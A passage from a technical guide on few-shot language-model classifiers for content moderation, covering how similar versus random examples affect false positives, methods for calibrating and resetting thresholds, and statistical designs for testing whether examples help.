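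The best result came from Llama 3.2 with similar examples and no definition, which caught 96.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 7.9% of the others. Across all 36 combinations of model and prompt, average recall was almost the same (95.9%), but the average false-positive rate was 32.4%. The lower false-positive rate at similar recall suggests better discrimination, but Bateni does not report the two rates separately for the zero-shot prompts, so d′ with and without examples cannot be compared.

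The size of the gain is hard to trust, because Bateni drew the examples from the test set itself and excluded only the text under review. For a text made from a template, the closest example was often the same sentence with one word changed. A forum would find such close matches that often only if most of its new posts were near-copies of old ones. Bateni acknowledges this problem and recommends drawing examples from a separate pool.

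### Several kinds of harm in one prompt

Zhang and colleagues first tested toxic comments, spam text messages and negative film reviews separately, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They selected similar examples both with and without an equal number from each label. For spam, similar examples with balanced labels worked best. With 128 examples, Llama 3.1 reached an F1 of 0.994 using this method and 0.970 using random examples. For toxic comments, the two methods tied at 0.971, and for film reviews, random examples were slightly better.

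Results from similar examples were unstable when the labels were not balanced, particularly for Llama. Only 13% of the messages in the spam pool were spam, so the messages most similar to a new one could easily all have the same label.

The researchers then merged the three collections and asked the models for one of two labels, "harmful" or "benign". With few examples in the prompt, similar ones gave a higher F1. As the number grew, random examples overtook them. The table shows the best F1 for each model and method, with the number of examples that produced it:

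| Model | Random | Similar, equal numbers of harmful and benign | Similar, equal numbers from all six original classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.918 (192) | 0.863 (48) | 0.836 (24) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.912 (192) | 0.870 (192) | 0.853 (192) |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.914 (96) | 0.883 (96) | 0.831 (12) |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than similarity once a prompt has enough examples. The last column fits this explanation. The method there always includes similar examples of all three kinds of harm, yet F1 is lower than with random examples. For a friendly text message, it would retrieve the toxic comments, spam messages and negative reviews that most resemble the message, which may make the message look harmful. Zhang and colleagues report F1 for each selection method but not the false-positive rate, so this effect is a guess.

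When the examples were random, mixing kinds of harm gave Llama a substantially higher false-positive rate than the separate classifiers had, with recall about the same or higher. The researchers think the varied examples taught the model a broader idea of harm. Wu and colleagues saw a similar broadening when examples of some illicit categories helped Mistral catch others.

The original prompt named only the two labels. When the researchers added short definitions of spam, toxic language and negative emotion, and of their harmless counterparts, false positives fell substantially while recall stayed about the same. Llama's best F1 rose from 0.918 to 0.934. The definitions probably improved the models' ability to distinguish the two classes, since a higher threshold for flagging content would, on its own, have reduced recall.

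In Bateni's tests, adding a definition of hate speech to a prompt that already contained examples left macro F1 unchanged or lowered it, except for a few small changes within the margin of error. The definition may not have helped because "hate speech" is a familiar term that the models already knew, whereas few people would expect a gloomy film review to count as "harmful" unless the prompt said so.

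Benign examples that look harmful can also reduce false positives. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues imagined a user who does not mind toxic language and added up to eight toxic comments labelled "benign" to the prompt. The classifier then wrongly flagged fewer ordinary text messages and film reviews, and F1 on both collections stayed the same or rose slightly. This supports the advice to put near-misses in the pool, although these comments would usually count as harmful.

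The researchers also tried the classifier on 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon, with 48 random examples per prompt. They expected examples from Mastodon to work better than examples from the public collections. The table shows the results, with d′ and c calculated from the two rates:

| Examples | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public collections | 88.3% | 20.3% | 2.02 | −0.18 |
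| Mastodon | 83.6% | 22.4% | 1.74 | −0.11 |
| Mastodon, with reasons | 80.0% | 1.9% | 2.92 | 0.62 |

Examples from the platform itself made the model worse at distinguishing between categories. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity of real posts, a third of which received more than one label when annotators could choose several. A post full of links might be both spam and harmless, and a label alone doesn't indicate which feature determined it.

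When each example's label came with a written reason, the false-positive rate dropped to 1.9%. Recall also fell, so the threshold had risen, but d′ increased by more than 1. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the reasons after seeing the correct labels. The new prompt also made the classifier give its own reason before each answer, which might have helped even without reasons in the examples. A builder could separate the two effects by asking the classifier for a reason without adding reasons to the examples.

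Both rates would also be different on ordinary Mastodon traffic. Half of the test posts were drawn from posts that an earlier version of the classifier had flagged, so difficult benign posts were much more common than usual.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many respects that no single one of them can settle whether similar examples are better:

| Study | Examples per prompt | Violating share of the examples | Violating share of the test set | Source of the benign examples |
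|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (open-weight models, random posts) | 30–50 | 67–80% | 2.4% | Accounts of organisations |
| Sun and Zhang | 10 notes | – | 62% | Notes from the platform's own cases |
| Zhang and colleagues (mixed harms) | 6–192 | 50% | 36% | Same collections as the test |
| Bateni | 8 | 50% | 69% | The test set itself |

The **number of examples** could explain the overall pattern. Similar material did best with eight examples or ten notes, and worst on Bluesky, where each call had at least thirty examples. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation directly by varying the number while keeping the models and the pool the same. But it does not apply to every task. On spam alone, similar examples still beat random ones when 128 were used, probably because spam messages repeat the same few formulas and the pool held hundreds of such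 messages. On a mixed task, the hundredth-closest example may share little more than a few words with the item.

Zhang and colleagues also tested label balance and found that similar examples became more reliable when each label had the same number of examples. On Bluesky, violating examples outnumbered safe ones, but the ratio was the same for typical and similar examples, so the imbalance alone cannot explain why similar ones did worse.

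The makeup of the example pool seems the most plausible reason for the poor result on Bluesky. HateCheck contains many harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, and Sun and Zhang's notes describe cases that models had got wrong. In both studies, retrieval for a harmless but suspicious item could return a text or note that supported a "benign" label. The Bluesky pool had few such posts, since its safe examples all came from organisations.

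No one has tested this explanation by adding ordinary harmless posts to the Bluesky pool and repeating the comparison. It also seems incomplete. With similar examples, Llama 4 flagged 30.9% of the posts in the safe set, even though these posts came from the same organisations as the safe examples, so the pool should have contained close benign matches for them. For Llama 4, the large share of violating examples may have mattered more than the lack of suitable safe ones.

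The evidence doesn't clearly show whether stronger models cope better with misleading neighbours. Gemini 3.5's steady results fit that idea, but the open-weight models used three combined calls and Gemini apparently did not, so the difference may not come from the models themselves. GPT-5.6 is also a strong closed model, and its tendency to flag content changed considerably when typical examples replaced the policy. Bateni found that the two larger models gained more from examples than the smallest one. But the larger models had about 3.2 billion parameters and the smallest had 2.6 billion, and the models came from different developers, so differences in training could explain the result just as well as size.

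Prevalence also affects which prompt has the higher F1. On the random Bluesky posts, replacing the policy with typical examples lowered Gemma 4's F1 from 0.52 to 0.47. If each prompt had the same sensitivity and false positive rate on a test set that was half unsafe, the same change would have raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.93. A method with many false positives can therefore have a high F1 on HateCheck, where most texts are hateful, and a low one on a sample of ordinary posts.

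None of the four studies reset the threshold before comparing the prompts, so some of their disagreements may reflect how readily the classifiers flagged posts. On Bluesky, the average false-positive rate rose from 13.6% to 28.7%, as it would if the threshold fell by about half a standard deviation of the benign scores. A higher threshold would solve the problem if similar examples raised all scores about equally, but not if they mainly raised the scores of harmless posts. To find out which happened, the researchers would need a score for each post and many more than 24 unsafe posts.

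## Resetting the threshold after adding examples

When examples make a classifier flag too much innocent content, the builder can keep the examples and raise the threshold. This brings the false-positive rate back down but usually loses some of the recall that the examples added.

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested PaLM 2, an earlier Google model, on comments that Google's reviewers had already judged. Five hand-picked examples, three violating and two benign, raised the smaller version's recall on violent extremism from 68.2% to 81.8%, but also raised the false-positive rate from 6.8% to 10.5%. A platform that could accept no more than the original 6.8% would have to raise the threshold. By the equal-spread formula, recall would then fall to about 75%, preserving about half of the gain.

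Resetting the threshold works best when the examples shift the scores without changing their order. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) reports this pattern for GPT-2 XL, a small early model that labelled film reviews after seeing four examples. When the researchers varied the mix and order of the examples' labels, F1 varied widely and rarely averaged as much as 0.8, while AUROC stayed steady and typically averaged above 0.95. The model ranked the reviews well with almost any set of examples, but the default threshold was often in the wrong place.

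### Setting the threshold on benign items

The most reliable method needs a collection of benign items that people have checked:

1. Freeze the prompt, including the policy, the label words, the examples and their order, and note the model version.
2. Collect benign items that are not in the prompt or the example pool. They should be a random sample of ordinary traffic, because a sample of difficult cases would push the threshold too high.
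3. Score each item with the frozen prompt.
4. Sort the scores and place the threshold so that the target share lies above it. For a target of 1% and 500 items, it goes between the fifth and sixth highest scores.
5. Score a separate collection of violating items. The share above the threshold is the recall.
6. Repeat all of this after any change to the prompt, the examples or the model.

In the earlier worked comparison, the few-shot classifier had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% would require a threshold of about 0.9 and reduce recall to 80%, the same as without examples. With better examples, recall would be 88% at that false-positive rate.

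The procedure needs scores that put the items in a useful order, but they don't have to be accurate probabilities. It also works with any ratio of violating to benign items in the test set, because the false-positive rate depends only on the benign ones. At Meta, Liu and colleagues flag an item when the probability of a violation reaches a cut-off, which they choose on validation data to meet a target for precision, recall or cost. A precision target requires validation data with the same prevalence of violations as live traffic.

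A low target rests on very few items. The table shows how uncertain the true false-positive rate is when the builder aims for 1%:

| Benign items scored | Items above the threshold | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 5 | 0.3–2.3% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.6–1.5% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.7–1.3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8–1.2% |

On the gaming forum, with its 9,500 benign posts, a threshold set on 500 items could produce about 30 to 220 false positives instead of the intended 95. If 1% is a firm limit, the builder should leave only one of the 500 items above the threshold. There is then about a 96% chance that the true false-positive rate is below 1%, but recall will be lower.

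Labelling errors make this worse. When Thomas and colleagues rechecked 100 of their benign comments, they thought 8% broke a policy and another 15% might do so in context. Among 500 items, an error rate of 8% would mean 40 violations labelled benign, and these would tend to have the highest scores. The five items that set the threshold could all be mislabelled, so the builder should reread the highest-scoring benign items before choosing a value.

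Recall is uncertain too. A recall of 80% measured on 200 violating posts has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points. If 5% of posts are violating, finding 200 of them in random traffic requires labelling about 4,000 posts.

The same steps apply when the builder selects new examples for each post, provided that every test item goes through the selection step. The pool must not contain copies of the test items, since a benign post that retrieves a copy of itself labelled "benign" will score too low. If the pool grows every day, the prompt is never frozen, so the builder has to rescore the test items on a schedule and after any large addition to the pool.

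### One prompt at several operating points

Thomas and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single few-shot prompt can serve quite different purposes if the cut-off is changed. For each comment, they gave the larger version of PaLM 2 the three most similar violating comments and the two most similar benign ones, and asked whether the comment broke the policy. They then applied different cut-offs to the probability the model gave to "Yes". The table shows the results for violent extremism on 10,000 violating and 10,000 benign comments. The false-positive rates in the last two rows are calculated from the published recall and precision.

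| Cut-off chosen for | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 99% recall | 99.1% | 45.5% |
| 95% recall | 95.0% | 14.2% |
| The model's own answer | 89.7% | 7.5% |
| 95% precision | 82.5% | 4.3% |
| 99% precision | 41.5% | 0.4% |

A platform that wants its reviewers to see fewer obviously harmless comments could use the setting in either of the first two rows. To remove posts without review, it would need something like the setting in the last row.

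The cut-offs meet their precision targets only because half of the test comments were violations. On a forum where 5% of posts are violations, the cut-off for 95% precision would give about 51%, and the one for 99% would give about 84%. For hate speech and harassment, no cut-off reached 99% precision even on the balanced test. The researchers suspect that some comments labelled benign were actually violations.

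### Estimating the offset without labels

Several methods are meant to find a suitable threshold without labelled test items. If a score is e(x) + b(D), as before, an input with no evidence either way would have an e(x) of zero, so its score would equal the offset, b(D).

Zhao and colleagues based contextual calibration on this idea. They put a text without content, such as "N/A", in the place of the item and use its score as the new threshold:

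t = log p(violating | "N/A", D) − log p(benign | "N/A", D)

In one prompt from "Calibrate Before Use" (Zhao et al., 2021), with two film reviews as examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. That equals log-odds of 0.48, so a review has to score above 0.48, instead of 0, to count as positive. The paper's method averages the probabilities for "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a missing word. This correction raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points, and it takes a few extra model calls for each set of examples.

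A truly neutral input is hard to find. An empty post doesn't violate the policy in a moderation prompt, so a good model might classify "N/A" as benign with 98% confidence. Contextual calibration would treat that answer as a bias and lower the threshold to −3.9, and the classifier would then flag far too many posts.

The typical vocabulary of a task can also bias a model. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave GPT-J meaningless strings of words to label as "hate" or "neutral". The model favored neither label when the strings were random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the words were drawn at random from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detectors.

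Their remedy, domain-context calibration, takes the words from unlabelled posts. The builder draws random words until the text is as long as an average post, repeats this M times (they used 20), and averages the probabilities:

p̄(label) = (1/M) × Σ p(label | random text, D)

t = log p̄(violating) − log p̄(benign)

For the tweets, the threshold would be ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. Fei and colleagues compared the two corrections on detecting hateful, ironic and offensive tweets. The table shows the average macro F1:

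| Model and examples | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, eight | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, eight | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Contextual calibration made results much worse when there were no examples and made little difference when there were eight. Domain-context calibration helped in every row, and about 50 unlabelled posts are enough to supply the words for its random texts. But if the forum takes those posts from its archive of removed posts, the random texts will be full of words like "aimbot", the threshold will rise too far, and the classifier will miss violations.

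Batch calibration dispenses with artificial inputs. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, run a batch of M real, unlabelled items through the prompt and subtract the average score from each item's score. The average is the new threshold:

t = (1/M) × Σ score(x, D)

On 13 language tasks with one example per class, this raised the average accuracy of the smaller of two PaLM 2 models from 66.2% to 74.4%, and of the larger from 75.2% to 81.1%. About ten unlabelled items were enough. Contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's average to 62.4%, partly because some tasks have two-part inputs. When the task was to judge whether a sentence answers a question, both parts had to be replaced with "N/A", and the model leaned toward "yes" because they matched. A classifier that judges a chatbot's reply to a request could have a similar problem, since "N/A" might look like a refusal.

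Zhou and colleagues also offer a version in which the builder multiplies the average by a strength, γ, chosen on labelled data. With 128 labelled items, this version raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%. For a classifier with two labels, however, choosing γ is the same as choosing a threshold, so this version amounts to the procedure with held-out items.

As *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) explains, these methods all compare an item's score with a reference point and differ only in the input that supplies that point. None of them changes the ranking of the items, so they cannot improve discrimination.

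Contextual and batch calibration can also fail when the classes are balanced, which should suit them. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested two open models on finding anomalies in computer logs, using no examples, two fixed examples or three examples similar to the test item. Half of the test items were anomalous, but neither method consistently corrected the models' tendency to give one answer too often.

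### When violations are rare

Batch calibration puts the threshold at the average score, so the classifier flags roughly half of all items. That is reasonable for a benchmark in which half the items violate the policy, but not for a platform where 2% do.

Consider the zero-shot classifier from the worked comparison, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Violating posts score 1.68 on average and benign posts −4.65, with a standard deviation of 2. If 2% of posts are violating, the average score is

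0.02 × 1.68 + 0.98 × (−4.65) = −4.5

This is close to the benign average, so nearly half of the benign posts lie above it. If added examples raised every score by 0.9, the average would also rise by 0.9, and the same posts would lie above it. The method therefore removes the offset that the examples introduce, but it also removes the model's correct tendency to score most posts as harmless.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* gives a more general correction, which multiplies the probability of each label by its true share and divides it by the share the model expects. If p̄ is the model's average probability of "violating" and π is the prevalence, the threshold is

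t = log(p̄ / (1 − p̄)) − log(π / (1 − π))

When π is 50%, the second term is zero. The paper notes that earlier methods assume the labels are equally common, and its own experiments do the same because the true shares are hard to estimate from a few examples. The table shows the effect of this assumption on 10,000 posts, of which 200 are violating. The classifier's average probability of "violating" is 5.6%.

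| Threshold | Violating posts flagged | Benign posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default (0) | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| Average score (−4.5) | 200 | 4,650 | 4% |
| Formula with π = 50% (−2.8) | 198 | 1,760 | 10% |
| Formula with π = 2% (1.1) | 124 | 21 | 86% |

With the true prevalence, the formula produces the fewest total errors, 97 compared with 138 at the default. But it misses 76 violating posts instead of 40, because it gives false positives and missed violations equal weight.

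The formula also requires the prevalence, and entering 4% instead of 2% would lower the threshold by 0.7. To estimate prevalence, the forum has to label a random sample of posts. A sample of 500 would contain about 490 benign posts, and the forum can use those to set the threshold directly.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested such corrections on several datasets, including one of hate speech, after changing how common each label was. It examined how well the probabilities from Jev and other models matched actual frequencies. It concluded that a content-free input is no substitute for correcting the assumed prevalence, and that most of the improvement came from calibrating on a development set.

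A builder who already has a good threshold and wants to change the examples can still use unlabelled posts to adjust it. The builder can score one batch of posts with both the old and new prompts, then move the threshold by the difference between the two averages. If the average rises from −4.5 to −3.6, the threshold should rise by 0.9. Prevalence cancels out because both prompts score the same posts. This method assumes that the new examples shift all the scores about equally, so it is a stopgap until the builder can rescore the labelled items.

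### Correcting each post separately

When examples are selected by similarity, each post gets its own offset. A builder could therefore repeat contextual calibration for every post, but this multiplies the number of calls. Tan and colleagues designed Surprise Calibration to avoid the extra calls.

Their method uses probabilities that the model already computes as it reads the prompt. Just before each example's label, the model assigns a probability p to each possible label. The method records −log p for the correct label, which is large when p is small, and log p for the other label. Suppose an example is labelled "violating" and the model had given "violating" a probability of 0.2 and "benign" 0.8. The method records 1.6 for "violating" and −0.2 for "benign".

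A small neural network reads these pairs in order and returns an adjustment, a, for each label. The corrected score is

score(x) + a(violating) − a(benign)

The researchers train the network on labelled items, adjusting it until the corrected probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The language model stays unchanged.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with two Qwen2.5 models. Each prompt contained three examples selected with BM25, with the closest last. The table shows accuracy on average and on one of the datasets, a collection of YouTube comments that the models sorted into spam and genuine comments:

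| Correction | Average, 3B model | Average, 7B model | Spam, 3B model | Spam, 7B model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74.1% | 77.4% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Batch calibration | 76.5% | 78.8% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Contextual, repeated for each item | 72.8% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 84.2% |
| Surprise Calibration | 78.7% | 81.0% | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Surprise Calibration had the highest average for both models. The spam test had only 392 comments, so the smaller model's gain of four points was about 16 comments. On the four hardest datasets, with 10 or 15 examples in the prompt, Surprise Calibration's lead over batch calibration shrank to less than one point.

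These results are promising for a classifier that retrieves its examples, but Tan and colleagues report only accuracy, so the extra correct answers could be additional violations caught, fewer false positives or both. If half of the training items are violating, the network will learn that share as the base rate. The builder would still have to set a threshold on the corrected scores with held-out benign posts. The method also needs the probabilities at each label inside the prompt, which a hosted model may not provide.

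### Models that return only a label

A classifier that returns no score has no threshold to move, but the builder can create a rough score by asking for the label several times at a temperature above zero and calculating the share of "violating" answers. Ten runs give only eleven possible scores and cost ten times as much as one. Most ordinary posts will get no "violating" answers, so the builder can't separate a post with a 0.1% chance of that answer from one with a 3% chance. The score is also noisy. If a post has a 30% chance of a "violating" answer on each run, a majority of five runs will still flag it 16% of the time.

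Repeated runs have a further use when a model reasons before it answers. The probability of the label then reflects one particular line of reasoning, and another attempt might reach the opposite conclusion. Liu and colleagues sample N lines of reasoning and average the label's probability over them:

p(violating | x) ≈ (1/N) × Σ p(violating | reasoning, x)

Averaging the scores from several runs moved some of them away from 0 and 1. On one of Meta's tasks, four runs at a temperature of 1 caught 5 percentage points more of the violations at 90% precision than a single run at a temperature of 0, and 32 runs did no better than four. But it is unclear how much the averaging contributed, because a single run at a temperature of 1 gained 3 points and eight runs also gained only 3. Temperatures above 1 gave worse results because the model returned malformed answers more often.

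The builder can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Pospisil (2026), in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, warns that there is no reason to expect this number to be accurate. The builder can still use it to set a threshold on held-out items, as long as violating posts tend to get higher numbers than benign ones. Ties are a more serious problem, since Sun, Sun and Geng found at most 13 distinct confidence levels. If 4% of benign posts share the highest value, the builder can have a false-positive rate of 0% or 4% but nothing in between.

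Pospisil recommends treating the model's answer as one input to a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that the builder fits to labelled data:

p(violating | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β × answer))

Here the answer is 1 for "violating" and 0 for "benign", and α and β are the fitted numbers. In Pospisil's test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reasoned briefly about whether tweets were ironic before returning a label, and it caught 96.5% of the ironic ones. The regression turned its "ironic" answers into a probability of 0.687 and its other answers into 0.188.

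These probabilities show how uncertain each label is, but they don't add any useful thresholds. The model's answer has only two values, so the builder can only flag every post, flag none or follow the label. The regression becomes useful with more inputs. Pospisil suggests repeated runs, the label's log-probability, answers to narrower questions, and data from outside the text. A forum could add the age of the account or the number of users who reported the post. Each input allows more distinct scores and may also improve discrimination, but the forum needs enough labelled posts to fit the regression and a separate set to choose the threshold.

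### Changing the policy instead

A builder can also make a classifier flag more or less content by rewriting the policy, which works even if the model returns only a label. Thomas and colleagues needed high recall in a pilot on user reports at Google, so they simplified the rules in the prompt. Their illustrative example replaces a ban on dehumanising or stereotyping people because of their race with a ban on any mention of a person's race.

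About 90% of the reports in that queue were unfounded. The researchers estimated that, at a recall of 95.1%, the model could spare human reviewers 41.5% of the queue. These figures imply that it would have sent reviewers slightly more than half of the unfounded reports. That was acceptable because people reviewed everything the model flagged. A platform that removes flagged posts automatically could not use such a broad rule.

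Rewriting the policy makes more sense when the errors have something in common. Suppose most of the gaming forum's false positives are jokes about killing opponents. Raising the threshold would release some of the jokes, along with veiled threats with similar scores. Adding a sentence that allows violence within the game could lower only the jokes' scores. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' test, adding definitions to the prompt reduced false positives while recall stayed about the same. Moderators and users can also read and debate a rule, which they cannot do with a threshold of 0.9.

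Nobody can predict how far a new sentence in the prompt will move the scores. Cacioli's instruction to answer conservatively barely shifted the criterion and made discrimination worse. If the builder broadens a rule only to raise recall, the prompt also stops describing what the platform prohibits, and the model may explain a flag by citing a rule that doesn't exist. It is better to write the policy to say what the platform means, then choose the examples, and set the threshold last, because changing the policy or the examples would make the threshold out of date.

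## Testing whether the examples changed anything

When recall rises after a builder adds examples, the examples may not be the reason. The builder may have changed the policy text at the same time, drawn a lucky set of examples, or tested too few violating posts to learn anything. These problems are hard to fix after the test, so the builder has to plan for them.

### The conditions to compare

The builder should keep the model version, policy, label words, output format and temperature the same throughout, and run every test item through each of these prompts:

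| Prompt | Runs | What it measures |
|---|---:|---|
| No examples | 1 | The starting point |
| Random examples | 10 | The effect of an ordinary set, and how much sets differ |
| Similar examples, whatever their labels | 1 | Similarity together with the neighbours' label mix |
| Similar examples, equal numbers of each label | 1 | Similarity with the label mix held constant |
| Off-topic examples of the same length | 3 | A longer prompt and repeated label words |

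Each run with random examples uses a new set in a new order, with equal numbers of each label. For the off-topic examples, the gaming forum could take steps from recipes, cut them to the length of the real examples, and randomly label half of them "violating" and half "benign". It should use these labels because, with labels like "sweet" and "savoury", the model might start giving those as answers, as happened with the nonsense labels in *In-Context Fixation*. If the recipes raise the flagging rate as much as real examples do, the increase isn't caused by what the examples show about cheating.

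Sun and Zhang took their random notes from the moderation system's own collection, so they had no off-topic control. Their figures rule out prompt length as the reason retrieval worked better than random notes, since prompts with random notes averaged 4,120 tokens and those with retrieved notes only 3,310.

Long examples can make it difficult to keep the policy constant. A builder who has to shorten the policy or split the task into several calls, as *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* did, should make the same change to the zero-shot prompt.

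The builder also has to choose the number of examples before the test or on separate items, as Sun and Zhang did. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, tried one to ten examples per class. When they used Llama 3.1 8B to detect extreme political bias in news articles, its F1 was 0.751 with one random example per class, 0.623 with four and 0.587 with ten. The drop could come from the number of examples or from the particular ones drawn, and telling which requires testing several draws at each number.

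On a set of 201 headlines, the same model scored 0.811 with nine random examples per class and 0.801 with ten chosen for variety. The standard error of each score is nearly 0.03, so if a builder tries twenty combinations on 201 items and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

### How many items, and which ones

The number of items needed depends on the smallest change worth detecting, δ, and on the share of items whose verdict changes in either direction, ψ. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the number is roughly

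n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

Suppose the examples make the classifier catch 12% of violating posts that it used to miss, and miss 2% that it used to catch. Then δ is 0.10 and ψ is 0.14. The table gives this case and three others:

| Change to detect | Newly flagged | No longer flagged | Items needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall up 10 points | 12% | 2% | 110 violating |
| Recall up 5 points | 7% | 2% | 280 violating |
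| False-positive rate up 2 points | 2.5% | 0.5% | 590 benign |
| False-positive rate up 1 point | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1,570 benign |

A forum might therefore collect 300 violating posts, 1,500 ordinary benign ones and 500 benign near-misses. With the 16 runs listed above, that comes to 36,800 classifications.

If 5% of posts violate the policy, finding 300 violations in random traffic means labelling about 6,000 posts. The archive of removed posts is a poor substitute because it contains only violations that someone has already caught, and these tend to be easy to detect. Four models given the full written policy had a recall of 96–98% on posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, but only 58–67% on random posts. A classifier that catches 97% of the test items has almost no room to improve, so a test on archived posts could miss a real benefit from examples. Posts that users reported or moderators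 disagreed about are better additions to the random sample.

The ordinary benign posts should come from random traffic, and the near-misses, which are benign posts that resemble violations, should form a separate set with its own false-positive rate. Testing only on easy benign posts can miss false positives. Gemma 4 flagged none of the posts from Bluesky's verified organisations, either with the full policy or with typical examples, but its false-positive rate on posts resembling known violations was 16% with the policy and 22% with the examples. If near-misses and ordinary posts are mixed, the combined rate depends on how many of each the builder included.

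The forum can find near-misses by searching its own posts for the ones most similar to known violations, as the Bluesky researchers did among 40 million posts. People can then label the results.

### Removing duplicates

The test set must not share posts with the example pool. Most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested could use the label of an example identical to the post being classified, so a few shared posts can make similar examples seem to help far more than they do.

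Comparing post IDs, as in the Bluesky study, misses the same text posted twice. A more thorough check is to remove exact matches, ignoring capitals, spaces and links, then find each test item's nearest neighbour in the pool and read the closest pairs. This also catches texts made from one template, which inflated the benefit of similar examples in Bateni's thesis.

On a live forum, however, some new posts are near-copies of old ones, and similar examples help with those. To measure that benefit fairly, the builder can fill the example pool with posts from before a certain date and test on posts from after it, which keeps the proportion of repeats realistic. Reporting the result with and without the repeats shows how much of the gain depends on them.

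### Checking labels where the prompts disagree

Two versions of a prompt give the same verdict on most items, and a labeling error on one of those items affects both versions equally. The comparison therefore depends on the items where the verdicts differ, so it makes sense to have people reread those. Reviewers should reread both the items that only the first version flagged and the items that only the second flagged, without knowing which version flagged each one.

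In the Bluesky study, the researchers closely examined posts that Gemma 4 flagged only with examples, but did not describe a similar check of posts that it flagged only with the written policy. Wu and colleagues checked both directions when they compared their few-shot classifier with a specialised one for Twitter, which gave them a comparison for judging the tweets that only the few-shot classifier flagged. Of those tweets, 62% were illicit or borderline, compared with 46% of the tweets that only the specialised classifier flagged.

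Medical researchers call this kind of selective rechecking discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* warns about its problems, which arise when researchers use the corrected labels to calculate each test's accuracy. If both prompts miss a violating post that someone mislabelled "benign", no one rereads it, and it still counts as a correct answer for both. Correcting only the disagreements can therefore make recall and the false-positive rate look better than they are, even when the measured difference between the prompts is correct.

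One remedy is to reread a random sample of the agreements too. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits the idea to Meier and shows how to estimate accuracy from such a sample. If reviewers reread 200 of 2,000 agreed items and correct four labels, about 40 of the 2,000 are probably wrong. Another option is to investigate the disagreements and report the findings without recalculating accuracy, as was done in *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints.

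### Intervals and paired tests

Each rate needs a confidence interval. The familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails near 0% and 100%. For a classifier that catches 22 of 24 violating posts, it gives an upper limit of 103%. The Wilson interval, which the joint-infection study used, avoids this. For a rate p measured on n items, its limits are

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n)

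Overlapping intervals do not mean that two prompts perform equally well. The intervals treat the two rates as if they came from different posts, but both prompts classified the same ones. McNemar's test uses this pairing. Among the violating items, let g be the number that the classifier catches only with examples (gained), and l the number that it catches only without them (lost). If the examples made no difference to recall, each of these g + l items would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, as in a coin toss. The exact p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

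p = 2 × Σ C(g + l, i) / 2^(g + l), with i running from 0 to the smaller of g and l

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. When g and l are equal, p is 1. With larger counts, the builder can instead calculate (g − l)/√(g + l) and call the change significant if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the exact McNemar test is too conservative and misses real differences. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, C(g + l, l)/2^(g + l), from the exact p-value. In 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded 5%.

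The builder should run McNemar's test separately on violating and benign items. If examples lead a classifier to catch 30 more violating posts but also wrongly flag 30 more benign ones, a single test on accuracy will show no change because the two effects cancel out. Sun and Zhang applied the test only to accuracy and did not correct for making nine comparisons. With that many tests, a p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence, so the builder should decide beforehand which comparison matters most.

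### Sixteen posts against twenty-two

The Bluesky study's results depend heavily on verdicts for individual posts. Gemma 4's recall on random posts rose from 0.67 with the full written policy to 0.92 when typical examples replaced most of the policy.

The published recalls show that the set has 24 unsafe posts, not the 27 that the paper's other prevalence figure suggests. All the recalls are possible with 24 posts. For example, 0.58, 0.67, 0.88 and 0.92 correspond to catching 14, 16, 21 and 22 of them. A recall of 0.92 is impossible with 27 posts, because 24 of 27 rounds to 0.89 and 25 of 27 to 0.93. Published flagging rates such as 11.54% also fit a total of 988 posts rather than 1,000, and 24 of 988 is 2.4%.

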